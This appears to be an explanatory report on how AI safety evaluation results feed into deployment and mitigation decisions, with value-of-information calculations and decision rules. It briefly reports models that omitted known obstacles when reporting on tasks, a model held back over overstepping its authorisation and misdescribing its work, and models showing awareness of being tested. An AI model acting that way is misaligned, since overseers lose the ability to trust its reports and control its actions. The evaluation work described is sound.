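# Whether AI Safety Evaluation Results Would Change Deployment and Mitigation Decisions

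## What AI evaluations test and which decisions they can inform

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of an AI model, run to help judge its risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies run these tests before and after releasing their frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose systems. Government institutes and specialist organisations also run evaluations. The results are meant to guide whether the company continues training the model, who may use it, and with what protections. Whether they do depends on the quality of the tests and on what the company is willing to do in response.

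### Three kinds of evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as help build a biological weapon or attack a network. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model does what its developers and users intend, such as staying within its authorised task and reporting truthfully on its work. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes what a model can do from what it is inclined to do, and argues that developers need to test for both because a model with the skills for a cyberattack can do damage either when a user directs it to or when it acts unprompted.

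A safeguard evaluation tests whether the protections around a model stop people from misusing it. Shevlane and colleagues counted a model's resistance to malicious users as part of alignment. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) now treats safeguards as a separate testing area in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The separation is useful because much of the protection is outside the model, in account checks and in classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers.

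SecureBio, an organisation that assesses AI models for biological risk, tested the biological capabilities of OpenAI's newest flagship model before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that a version with its biological classifiers switched off answered about 61% of the questions correctly on a difficult virology exam, against 21.6% for human experts. SecureBio excluded refused questions from the score, so it reflects what the model knows, and a customer would get much less out of the model with all the protections on. The score was only about three percentage points higher than that of the previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and SecureBio saw no distinct jump in biological ability.

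The security company Gray Swan tests models' safeguards and publishes running scores in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its researchers try to talk models into helping with chemical or biological weapons and record the chance that a single attempt succeeds. On the chemical test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7%. At a rate of 1.4%, a persistent attacker would still have an even chance of at least one success after about fifty tries, on the crude assumption that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

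The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes an OpenAI finding from the same month that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling model Sol behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on a task.

Shevlane and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. To deploy such a model, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance about the model's behaviour. On this view, capability results determine how much protection the model needs, while safeguard and alignment results provide evidence about whether the developer has that protection.

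### The choices a result could alter

A developer faces a run of decisions over the life of a model, and an evaluation result could in principle alter any of them:

- Start or continue training. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing weaker predecessors first, and delaying a planned training run, pausing a current one or training a smaller model if the results are worrying enough. OpenAI took up the matter in September 2026, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company argued there that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does.
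- Use the model internally. Employees put new models to practical work before customers see them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage.
- Release it to customers or the public.
- Restrict who gets it. A developer can keep the full model, or a version with fewer safeguards, for users it has vetted.
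- Add or strengthen a mitigation, meaning any measure that lowers risk. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it set its cyber classifiers to a temporarily wider safety margin because of the model's abilities, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains. The price of a wide margin is that the classifiers block more harmless requests.
- Delay. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was dissatisfied with how well the earlier model stayed within its authorisation and how it described its work to users.
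- Withdraw the model, or tighten access to it, after release. Testing has to go on at this stage because users find new applications and developers update their models. Withdrawal works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Once a company has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall the copies.

Few of these choices are yes or no. Someone who looked only for cancelled releases would conclude that evaluations hardly ever matter, because they would miss cases where a result changed a classifier setting or a list of eligible customers. It would also be a mistake to treat every change as an adequate response, since a company can make a small adjustment after a worrying result that called for a large one.

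### Who decides and who advises

At a frontier developer, the company's leadership generally makes the choice. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a group of senior staff from across the company, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends the type and level of safeguards that a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) had announced that this committee would become an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter. In its November 2026 account, OpenAI wrote that the advisory group *may* review the company's determinations at each stage, which leaves open how many of them the group sees.

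Formally, then, the advisory group cannot block a release by itself. Executives would have to act on the evaluation result, or the board would have to be willing to overrule them. Those executives are responsible for the company's revenue as well as its safety.

Outside evaluators are further removed from deployment decisions. AISI judged the science too young for an independent test to certify that a system is safe. It saw its role as checking companies' claims, telling developers where their safeguards are weak and keeping governments informed. Developers can still act on such advice. After SecureBio told OpenAI about a weakness in how an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused dangerous requests, OpenAI supplied a corrected version before launch.

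In November 2026 OpenAI gave much deeper access to four organisations, listed in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Their influence will come through what they find and publish. According to terms from Apollo quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed from a report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but said the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

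None of this includes a power of approval. Shevlane and colleagues thought a mature regulatory system might give that power to an outside auditor or a regulator, at least for risky training runs.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

Most of what the public knows about these decisions comes from two types of document. One is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it watches for and what it will do if a model acquires them, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The earliest dates from September 2023, and in May 2024 sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul agreed to publish one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed by December 2025. All twelve companies described protections for deployed models, but only nine set capability thresholds,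 the levels of ability at which a company promises to act. Nine gave conditions for halting a deployment and eight for halting development, so a company can have a framework without having said what finding would make it stop.

Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California now requires large frontier developers to publish one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers such legal duties and is separate from the company's own policy.

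A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its evaluations and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on training data, the company's internal use of the model, the model's biological, cyber and self-improvement abilities, and safeguards. Google splits this material between a model card and a safety report, which ran to 14 and 217 pages for Gemini 4 Argon, its frontier model of autumn 2026 (thezvi, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

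A system card presents results and safeguards together, but it does not always make clear whether the results led to the safeguards. Anthropic stated the connection for the wider cyber margin on Opus 5.5. The connection is less clear in the same card's treatment of biology. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 could assist with known types of chemical and biological weapon but not with novel ones, and it applied the same expanded safeguards as on two earlier models. A different finding might have led to a different decision, or Anthropic might have applied the same safeguards whatever the tests showed. To tell which, a reader would need to know what Anthropic would have done if the model had crossed the higher threshold.

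### Whether a test is accurate and whether anyone would act on it

Behind that example lies a general principle: a result that would leave every choice as it was is worth nothing to the person choosing.

Suppose a patient has stubbed a small toe, which is swollen but straight. The doctor will tape it to the next toe and advise rest, whether the bone has a hairline crack or the toe is only bruised. An X-ray would distinguish the two almost perfectly, but it would not change the treatment. If the toe were crooked, an equally accurate X-ray would be worth taking because it could show a displaced break, which would need setting.

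The principle applies to every result a test might produce, including those that don't occur. If a developer tests a model, finds nothing and releases it as planned, the test still had value, provided that a bad result would have stopped the release. Decision theorists have a formula for calculating that value. The principle also applies to one decision-maker at a time. A finding that makes no difference to a company's launch may matter a great deal to a government preparing its defences, and AISI includes such preparedness among the reasons for independent testing.

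Much of the public argument about AI evaluations is about their accuracy. A capability test can understate what a model will do for someone with better tools, so OpenAI treats a single measurement as a lower bound. In an alignment test, a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, and thezvi quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than its predecessor. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic research suggesting that testing safeguards with single questions and refusal rates may miss what a model does over a long conversation.

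Better tests would ease all of these problems, but they would not change the decision of a company that intends to release the model with the same safeguards whatever the tests show. A company that is willing to act on the results still needs accurate tests, because following a bad test can leave it worse off than running none. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) point out that a test that misses a critical danger can lead to risky decisions, while one that is too strict can bring needless restrictions and reduce the trust evaluators will need when a real danger appears.

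Gekker and colleagues, who build cybersecurity evaluations at the firm Pattern Labs, recommend that evaluators find out who will use the result and which decision depends on it before designing any task. Their running example is an official who must decide whether to allow the deployment of a system that might help ordinary software developers attack critical infrastructure. The design depends on whether the test alone will settle the question or experts will weigh it with other evidence. It also depends on which infrastructure the official is responsible for, since a state without nuclear plants does not need a nuclear scenario. Gekker and colleagues would also have the experts agree on the danger threshold while the test is being designed, because a dispute at that point does far less harm than one over a finished result.

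## When a test result has value: the calculation

The value of information is how much a decision improves, on average, when the decision-maker learns a result before choosing instead of after. It equals the expected loss of the best choice without the test, minus the expected loss when the decision-maker sees the result first and can choose based on it. An expected loss is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability.

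In symbols, let L(a) be the loss from taking action a, which is uncertain because it depends on whether the model is dangerous. Let z be a test result, P(z) its probability and E an expected value. Then:

Value = [min over a of E[L(a)]] − [sum over z of P(z) × (min over a of E[L(a) | z])]

In the term before the minus sign, the decision-maker picks one action and keeps it whatever the truth is, while in the term after it, they pick the best action for each test result. The test's value comes entirely from being able to choose the action based on the result.

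The idea comes from mid-century statistics. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), David Blackwell set out a way to determine when one experiment is at least as useful as another, whatever the decision. He extended this work in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) brought the value of a particular experiment into business decisions, and Ronald Howard wrote on the same subject in 1966 under the name "information value theory".

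Raiffa and Schlaifer calculate the value of a test before anyone runs it. For each possible result, they compare the action the decision-maker would then take with the one chosen without the test. The improvement is the value of that result, and it is zero if the original choice stands. Averaging over the possible results gives the expected value of the test, and subtracting the cost of testing gives its net gain.

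Losses need a common unit, but it does not have to be money. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a clinic director who must choose between an old drug and a new one with unpleasant side effects. He measures results by the number of patients cured. To account for the side effects, he asks how much better the new drug's cure rate would have to be, if he knew it exactly, before he would switch. An AI developer could similarly ask how long a delay it would accept to avoid a given harm.

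### Why the value is never negative

Leaving aside the cost of testing, the expected value of a test can't be negative for a single decision-maker who is free to ignore the result. Whatever the result, the decision-maker can still take the action that would have been best without the test, so the best action given that result is at least as good. Averaged over all results, the expected loss with the test therefore can't exceed the expected loss without it.

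The same argument explains the X-ray of the stubbed toe. A test has zero value if the default is still a best action whatever the result, and positive value if at least one result with a real chance of occurring would make another action strictly better.

Both conditions on the decision-maker matter. A company that finds a dangerous capability may have to tell a regulator, or may lose customers when the news gets out. Because other people react to the finding, testing can leave the company worse off, even if the public is better off. A company that is required to act on a test result can also end up worse off for testing, as the numbers below show.

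### A worked example

A developer is about to release a model that might have a dangerous capability. The figures are invented and the units are arbitrary. Releasing as planned loses 100 if the capability is present and nothing if it is absent. Releasing with extra safeguards loses 30 if the capability is present, because the safeguards prevent most but not all of the harm. It loses 10 if the capability is absent, because the safeguards take time to build and block some harmless requests.

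Let p be the probability that the capability is present. The expected loss from releasing as planned is 100p. The expected loss from adding safeguards is 30p + 10(1 − p), which simplifies to 10 + 20p. The two losses are equal when 80p = 10, so the switch point is 12.5%. The developer should release as planned below that probability and add the safeguards above it. A larger loss from delay would raise the switch point.

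If the developer's prior (its probability before testing) is 10%, the expected loss is 10 from releasing as planned and 12 from adding safeguards. So without a test, the developer releases as planned.

Now it considers a test that detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. It helps to picture 1,000 models like this one, of which 100 are dangerous:

- The test flags 80 of the dangerous models and 90 of the safe ones. A flagged model therefore has a 47% chance of being dangerous (80 out of 170), which is well above the switch point, so the developer adds safeguards.
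- The test clears 20 dangerous models and 810 safe ones. A cleared model has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous, so the developer releases it as planned.

The total loss is 80 × 30 for the dangerous models the test caught, 90 × 10 for the false alarms and 20 × 100 for the dangerous models it missed. That makes 5,300, or 5.3 per model. The test cuts the expected loss from 10 to 5.3, so it is worth 4.7.

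Raiffa and Schlaifer's method gives the same answer. A clean result does not change the plan, so it has no value. A flag reduces the developer's expected loss from about 47 to about 19, a saving of 27.6. The chance of a flag is 17%, so the test's expected value is 0.17 × 27.6, or about 4.7.

With a perfect test, the developer would add safeguards to all 100 dangerous models and no others, for an expected loss of 3. That test would be worth 7. The imperfect test is worth 2.3 less, 1.4 because of missed dangers and 0.9 because of false alarms. No test of this capability could be worth more than 7 to this developer, so 7 is also the most it should spend on one. Raiffa and Schlaifer recommend calculating this limit early, because it is much easier to find than the value of a real test and it rules out tests that cost more than they could be worth.

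### The range of priors in which the test can change the choice

The test was useful because the developer's prior was fairly close to the switch point. The same test may be useless to someone who is already nearly sure either way.

The limits follow from Bayes' theorem, by which the odds after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the danger is present divided by its probability if the danger is absent. For a flag it is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. For a clean result it is 20% divided by 90%, or 2/9.

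The switch point of 12.5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 7. A flag raises the developer's odds to at least 1 to 7 only if they start at 1 to 56 or above, a prior of about 1.8%. Below that prior, release is still the best choice after a flag. A clean result lowers the odds to 1 to 7 or below only if they start at 9 to 14 or below, a prior of about 39%. Above that prior, safeguards are still the best choice after a clean result.

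| Prior | Danger if flagged | Danger if cleared | Expected loss without test | Expected loss with test | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% | 0.2% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% | 10.0 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| 12.5% | 53% | 3.1% | 12.5 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| 25% | 73% | 6.9% | 15.0 | 11.8 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 89% | 18% | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

The small mismatches are due to rounding. The value is highest at the switch point, where the developer is indifferent between the two actions and any evidence will decide the choice.

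At a prior of 1%, a flag multiplies the developer's estimated probability of danger by more than seven, but the developer still shouldn't add safeguards. Adding them after a flag would raise its expected loss from 1 to 1.43. At a prior of 50%, dropping safeguards after a clean result would raise the expected loss from 20 to 22.5. The zeros in the table therefore depend on the developer disregarding the test in both cases.

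This approach comes from medicine. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Only between the two should the doctor test and base treatment on the result. In the AI example, safeguards take the place of treatment, the testing threshold is 1.8%, and the test-treatment threshold is 39%.

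Pauker and Kassirer also counted the risks of the test itself, which narrow the range. If running the AI test caused a loss of 1 unit, it would be worth running only for priors between about 3.5% and 35%.

*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, gives a real example of a probability above the upper threshold. Over 90% of men with typical angina, chest pain closely linked to exertion, have coronary artery disease. An exercise test detects about 70% of cases and wrongly flags about 15% of people without the disease. An abnormal result raises the probability of disease from 90% to 98%, and a normal result lowers it only to 76%. Most doctors would start treatment at a probability well below 76%, so neither result would change their decision to treat.

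The chapter adds that a test result that changes the treatment is useful only if the new treatment leaves the patient better off. For an AI developer, this means the added safeguards would have to reduce the harm. If the extra safeguards in the example did not reduce the loss of 100, a flag that led the developer to add them would incur their cost without any benefit.

### Comparing tests and repeating them

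A more accurate test widens the range of priors at which a result would change the decision. The developer with a prior of 1% would respond to a flag if the false-alarm rate were 5% instead of 10%, because a flag would then raise its estimate of the probability that the model is unsafe to about 14%. The more firmly someone believes a model is safe, the more accurate a test has to be before it can reasonably change their mind.

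Blackwell showed that when there are only two possible states, such as dangerous and safe, two tests can be compared by their rates of false alarms and misses. A test with lower rates of both is at least as good for any decision. When one test has fewer misses but more false alarms, the better choice can depend on the losses from each kind of error.

A more sensitive test might catch 95% of dangerous models but wrongly flag 30% of safe ones. In the example, it would be worth about 4.0, less than the original test's 4.7, because the developer would add unnecessary safeguards more often. If adding safeguards to a safe model caused a loss of 2 instead of 10, the sensitive test would be worth about 0.9 and the original only about 0.2. Both values are low because the developer would then add safeguards by default. An evaluator can't tell which test to build without knowing the size of that loss.

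Repeating a test is worth much less than running it once. After a clean result, the developer's probability is 2.4%, which is just inside the range, so another test of the same quality could still matter. After a flag, it is 47%, which is outside the range. A clean result on the repeat would lower it only to about 16%, so the developer would still keep the safeguards. Calculated before the first test is run, the option to repeat adds about 0.3 to the original value of 4.7.

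Even that assumes the two tests make their errors independently. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* warns that medical researchers seldom check this assumption. The assumption looks doubtful for AI evaluations too, because two tests run with the same weak tools are likely to miss the same abilities.

### A model of detection without a decision

The example takes the 80% detection rate as given. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) formally models how such a rate could arise. It ranks tests by the severity of the danger each can reveal and describes how sensitive the set of tests is at each level. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level of danger that any test detects. In the model, a test never detects a danger beyond the AI system's real ability, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

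From this they calculate how far the estimate tends to fall short and how likely the evaluator is to notice that a system has crossed a capability threshold. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of noticing is 1 − exp(−kd), where k is the sensitivity and d is how far the system has gone past the threshold. If a system has an 80% chance of detection, one half as far past the threshold has only a 55% chance. A single detection rate therefore doesn't show that a test is most likely to miss systems that have only just become dangerous.

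Assuming there are no false alarms can also make the tests look more useful than they are. Under that assumption, the test in the worked example would be worth 5.6, and a flag would justify safeguards at any prior above zero.

Bova and colleagues present their work as a way to think about the value of information from dangerous-capability testing, but they supply only part of what the calculation needs. Their model produces an estimate of danger and a probability of detection. It doesn't explicitly include the harms a dangerous system could cause, which they consider one of its strengths. Without a set of actions and their losses, the model can't be used to work out whether detecting a danger earlier would have been worth anything. They do acknowledge in the text that competition between AI companies can prevent the relevant people from acting on a good estimate.

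### When the ability to respond is limited

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, include the response in their model of a firm that has deployed an AI agent to customers and can't directly observe how reliable it is. The firm can pay people to review a sample of the agent's sessions and pay engineers to do a limited amount of repair. The agent's reliability also drifts for reasons the firm can't identify from its records, such as a vendor changing the underlying model.

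Their Proposition 1 applies the zero-value condition to this firm. If the firm cannot adjust its repairs in response to the evaluation's findings, it expects the same loss from failures with or without the evaluation, regardless of the sample size or how often it repeats the evaluation. The evaluation's gross value is therefore zero, and its net value is minus its cost. Zhang and Esposito conclude that a firm cannot judge its evaluation and repair budgets separately.

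The proposition applies to a firm with no engineers to spare, and also to one with plenty of engineers but a fixed repair schedule, meaning a list of repairs that will go ahead whatever the reviewers find. If the firm instead sets a rule in advance, such as "repair whatever fails", the engineers' work still depends on the findings, so the evaluation keeps its value.

Under Proposition 3, being able to repair more does not always make a firm's evaluations more valuable. Zhang and Esposito illustrate this with an agent that has two possible failure modes. Exactly one is real and carries a loss of 10, and the firm thinks each is equally likely to be real. Each repair costs 1.

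If the firm can make only one repair and has no evaluation, it picks a failure mode at random. It has an even chance of avoiding the loss of 10, so it expects to gain 5, minus the 1 it spends on the repair. An evaluation that identifies the real failure lets it gain 10 for the same cost. If the firm can make two repairs, it makes both without an evaluation and gains 10 at a cost of 2. The evaluation then saves it only the cost of the unnecessary repair, which is 1.

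| Repairs the firm can make | Net gain without evaluation | Net gain with evaluation | Value of the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Two | 8 | 9 | 1 |

So the value rises from 0 to 5 and then falls to 1, and the evaluation is worth most to a firm that can make repairs but has to choose among them. If repairs were free, the value would fall to 0 instead of 1, because the firm would fix everything whatever the result.

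AI developers are often in that position shortly before a launch. A safeguards team with time to close only one weakness gains a lot from a test that shows which of two suspected weaknesses is real. If it could easily close both, it should do that and spend the testing effort on something else. Zhang and Esposito suggest checking whether findings are piling up waiting for engineers. If they are, the firm is short of repair capacity, and more findings will not help much.

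Their Proposition 2 addresses how often to test, given that a result loses value as the system in use drifts away from the one tested. Under some simplifying assumptions, including that sampling error is small compared with the drift, the best interval between evaluations is √(2c/κq), where c is the cost of an evaluation, κ measures the loss from acting on a wrong estimate, and q is the rate of drift. If the drift is four times as fast, the firm should test twice as often.

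The working paper is preliminary. Its field data come from an AI agent that interviews job applicants and do not test Propositions 1 and 3, which rest on the mathematics. Proposition 1 needs little further support because it nearly restates the definition. How well the two-failure example applies to a particular developer depends on whether its engineers can choose repairs as freely as the model assumes.

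### If nobody knows the probabilities

An obvious objection is that nobody can quantify the chance that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, or the harm if it did. The example avoided this problem by using made-up figures.

The objection is right that a figure like 4.7 is too precise for a real evaluation. But checking whether the value is zero requires only knowing which action the decision-maker would rank first under each possible result. A release committee can ask what it would do if the test raised an alarm and what it would do if the test came back clean. If it would take the same action in both cases, the test has no value to that committee, and no estimate of the probabilities would change that.

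When numbers are needed, rough ones are often enough. The example's test can change the choice even if the developer can say only that the probability that the model is dangerous is between 3% and 30%. The estimate of harm can also be rough. If the prior stays at 10%, the developer should add safeguards after a flag and release as planned after a clean result for any loss from releasing a dangerous model between about 41 and about 435, a tenfold range around the example's 100.

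If the loss were 200, the developer's best choice without a test would be to add the safeguards. The test would still be worth 4.7, but all of that value would now come from the clean result, which would let the developer leave the safeguards out.

Doctors have the same difficulty but still use thresholds. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* says that assigning a probability to a patient's condition is "largely guesswork" in practice. But it also reports that many physicians would start treating a suspected blood clot in the lung at a probability of only 5 to 10% if they could not safely run the definitive test. Choosing a threshold for action can be easier than estimating the probability.

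Raiffa and Schlaifer thought that people who refuse to state their probabilities and losses rely on something worse. They complained that most statisticians of their day made decisions by treating .05 and .95 with the "superstitious awe" that people usually reserve for the number 13. A capability threshold has much the same weakness if a company picks it because it is a round number, without asking what would follow from crossing it.

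A harder version of the objection is that a committee may be so uncertain that it can't rank its options even after imagining the result. For example, it may not know whether a 60% score on a virology exam would call for stronger safeguards, a delay, or no action. The committee then can't say what the test is for or conclude that it is worthless. But to use the result, it would eventually have to decide what such a score calls for, and it doesn't need the actual score to decide that.

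## Fixing the decision rule before the test

A decision rule states, before testing, which action follows from which result. A committee that decides in advance what to do if a model scores 60% on a virology exam has the start of one. The developer in the worked example had a very short rule, which was to add safeguards after a flag and release as planned after a clean result. A real company needs a longer rule because results can come late or incomplete, and people will argue about them.

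### The parts of a rule

Suppose a developer is about to test whether a new model can break into company networks. A complete rule for that test has seven parts, and an invented version might read like this:

| Part | What the developer writes down |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The model takes over at least 5 of 20 simulated company networks without human help. |
| Evidence that counts | Testers use the version intended for release, with its cyber classifiers off and the best available tools. The model gets five attempts at each network, and one success is enough. The test is valid only if at least 18 of the networks work properly. |
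| Action | At 5 or more, only vetted customers get the full model. Everyone else gets a version whose cyber classifiers have passed a separate safeguard evaluation. At 2 or fewer, the developer releases the model as planned. |
| Person who decides | The chief executive, after written advice from the head of security. |
| Deadline | Testers report ten working days before launch, and the chief executive decides within five. If the report is late, the launch moves back by the same number of days. |
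| Default if the result is unclear | If the model takes over 3 or 4 networks, or the test is invalid, the developer acts as if the score were 5 until a repeat test settles it. |
| Departure from the rule | The chief executive may depart from the rule only by sending written reasons to the board before launch. The system card reports the departure, which lapses after 60 days. |

The threshold is the hardest part to get right. Gekker and colleagues want it to be convenient to measure, closely tied to the danger, and easy for experts to resolve once they see the results. Five networks out of twenty is easy to measure and resolve, but its link to real danger is weaker. In their running example of an attack on critical infrastructure, they suggest a threshold at which the model's malicious code would probably get past standard security products, because code that basic defences catch would do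 little damage. By that reasoning, the simulated networks need to run ordinary security software, or five takeovers may be very weak evidence of danger.

Gekker and colleagues also prefer capability thresholds to risk thresholds. Experts can agree on whether a model took over five networks much more easily than on whether the probability of danger has passed 12.5%, the switch point in the worked example. Someone still has to think about risk to choose the number five, but they can do it once, in advance.

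The evidence part of the rule specifies the version and the tools because otherwise a developer could test an early version with poor tools and count the low score. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents in products, proposes a record that ties one version of a product and one limited claim to one decision. If a company accepts the remaining uncertainty, the record also names the person accountable, explains why the uncertainty is tolerable, and gives an expiry date and the events that would require a new check. Like that expiry date, the 60-day lapse in the table is meant to stop an exception made for one launch from becoming normal practice.

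The same paper allows "insufficient evidence" as a decision. Writing that option into the rule stops a committee from treating a broken test as a pass.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) lists what should accompany a published evaluation result, including a statement of which outcomes trigger which actions. The researchers drew up the list after reviewing 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewing people who run or use evaluations. Current reporting is far from this standard. In their survey of 635 benchmarks, the median benchmark had documentation for about 11% of the fields they checked.

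A system card is published after the test, so a reader can't tell from the card alone when the developer wrote the decision rule in it. Reuel and colleagues leave commitments made before a test to other mechanisms, such as preregistration, in which researchers file a dated plan before collecting data. An AI developer could similarly publish its rule before the test, or give a dated copy to an outside evaluator if publication would reveal too much about the test.

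### Why the rule has to come first

Once the result is in, everyone knows which reading of the rule would allow the launch. If the model took over six networks, someone can ask whether "taking over" a network should require control of every machine or only the important ones. Someone else can point out that two of the networks were unusually easy. These may be good points, but the same people could have made them a month earlier, before they knew which decision they would favour.

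The worked example gives a rough idea of how dismissing flags affects a test's value. All of the test's value of 4.7 came from adding safeguards after a flag. If the developer dismisses half the flags, regardless of whether the model is dangerous, the value falls by half, to about 2.35. If it dismissed every false alarm and kept every correct flag, the value would rise to 5.6. So disputing a result can improve a decision, provided the dispute is about whether the model is dangerous.

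People who want to ship a model have much more reason to look for faults in a result that flags it than in one that clears it. In the example, the test cleared 20 dangerous models in every 1,000, and anyone who examines only the flagged models will miss them.

*MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models in high-stakes fields, asks developers to set minimum scores before they see the results, so that nobody can choose a threshold to fit them. The researchers admit that they skipped this step in their own trial, on a system that produced statistical reports. Only after seeing the scores did they work out that a minimum of 0.80 on every measure would have failed the system on two of them, its comparison of methods and its treatment of limitations. A low enough minimum would have passed it. The researchers recorded no release.

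Anthropic's biological testing of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model in November 2026, left a similar gap. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that graders estimated teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel biological weapons. thezvi agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have crossed it. Without such a number, outsiders can see that the model has improved but not how close Anthropic is to changing its safeguards.

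### If-then commitments

The best-known decision rules in AI are if-then commitments, which require mitigation Y to be in place if a model has capability X. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, used this form. It set up AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous organisms. ASL-2 covered the models that existed then, and ASL-3 covered the next level of risk. A model that reached a level would need that level's protections, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if the protections weren't ready.

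Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gave the fullest account of it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment. His main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. He first picks a "tripwire", the capability that calls for action. A model reaches it when its advice, including answers to questions as they come up, would give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon.

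The "then" part has two requirements. The developer may deploy such a model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice from it. It may store the model only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights, since anyone who has them can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that can't meet these requirements should neither deploy nor store the model until it can. Karnofsky thought that in practice this probably means pausing development when warning signs appear, before the model reaches the tripwire.

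An ideal test of the tripwire would give determined novices a model and basic equipment, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes progressively more practical alternatives: laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, trials in which a human expert plays the part of a future model over Slack, and finally simple question sets, which were the usual method in 2024.

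Question sets are strictly easier than the real task of advising a weapon-maker. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to be good at that task, so a low score can justify going ahead. A high score removes that justification but doesn't prove that the model can do the real task. Developers can allow for this by carrying out the "then" part of an if-then commitment when tests suggest that the model is near the tripwire, instead of waiting for proof that it has reached it.

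Karnofsky saw the commitments as a compromise between people who expected the dangerous capability soon and people who thought it might never arrive. The first group would get the safeguards it wanted, and the second would expect to do little more than some testing. Under the commitments, evaluators would also have a definite question to answer, and safety teams would know what they had to build and by when. This seems right, but the compromise works only if both groups accept the same test of whether the capability has arrived, and Karnofsky himself called the science of such tests very young.

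### What current frameworks fix and what they leave to judgement

Anthropic has revised its policy many times. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and no longer contains that general pledge to pause.

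Version 3.4 has thresholds for known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The automated research threshold is the most exact. Anthropic will consider it met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI roughly doubles the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did at the earlier rate.

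The policy is much less definite about evidence. Anthropic's 2023 version specified tests in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with an "affirmative case" that a model is far enough from the threshold. In version 3.4, Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

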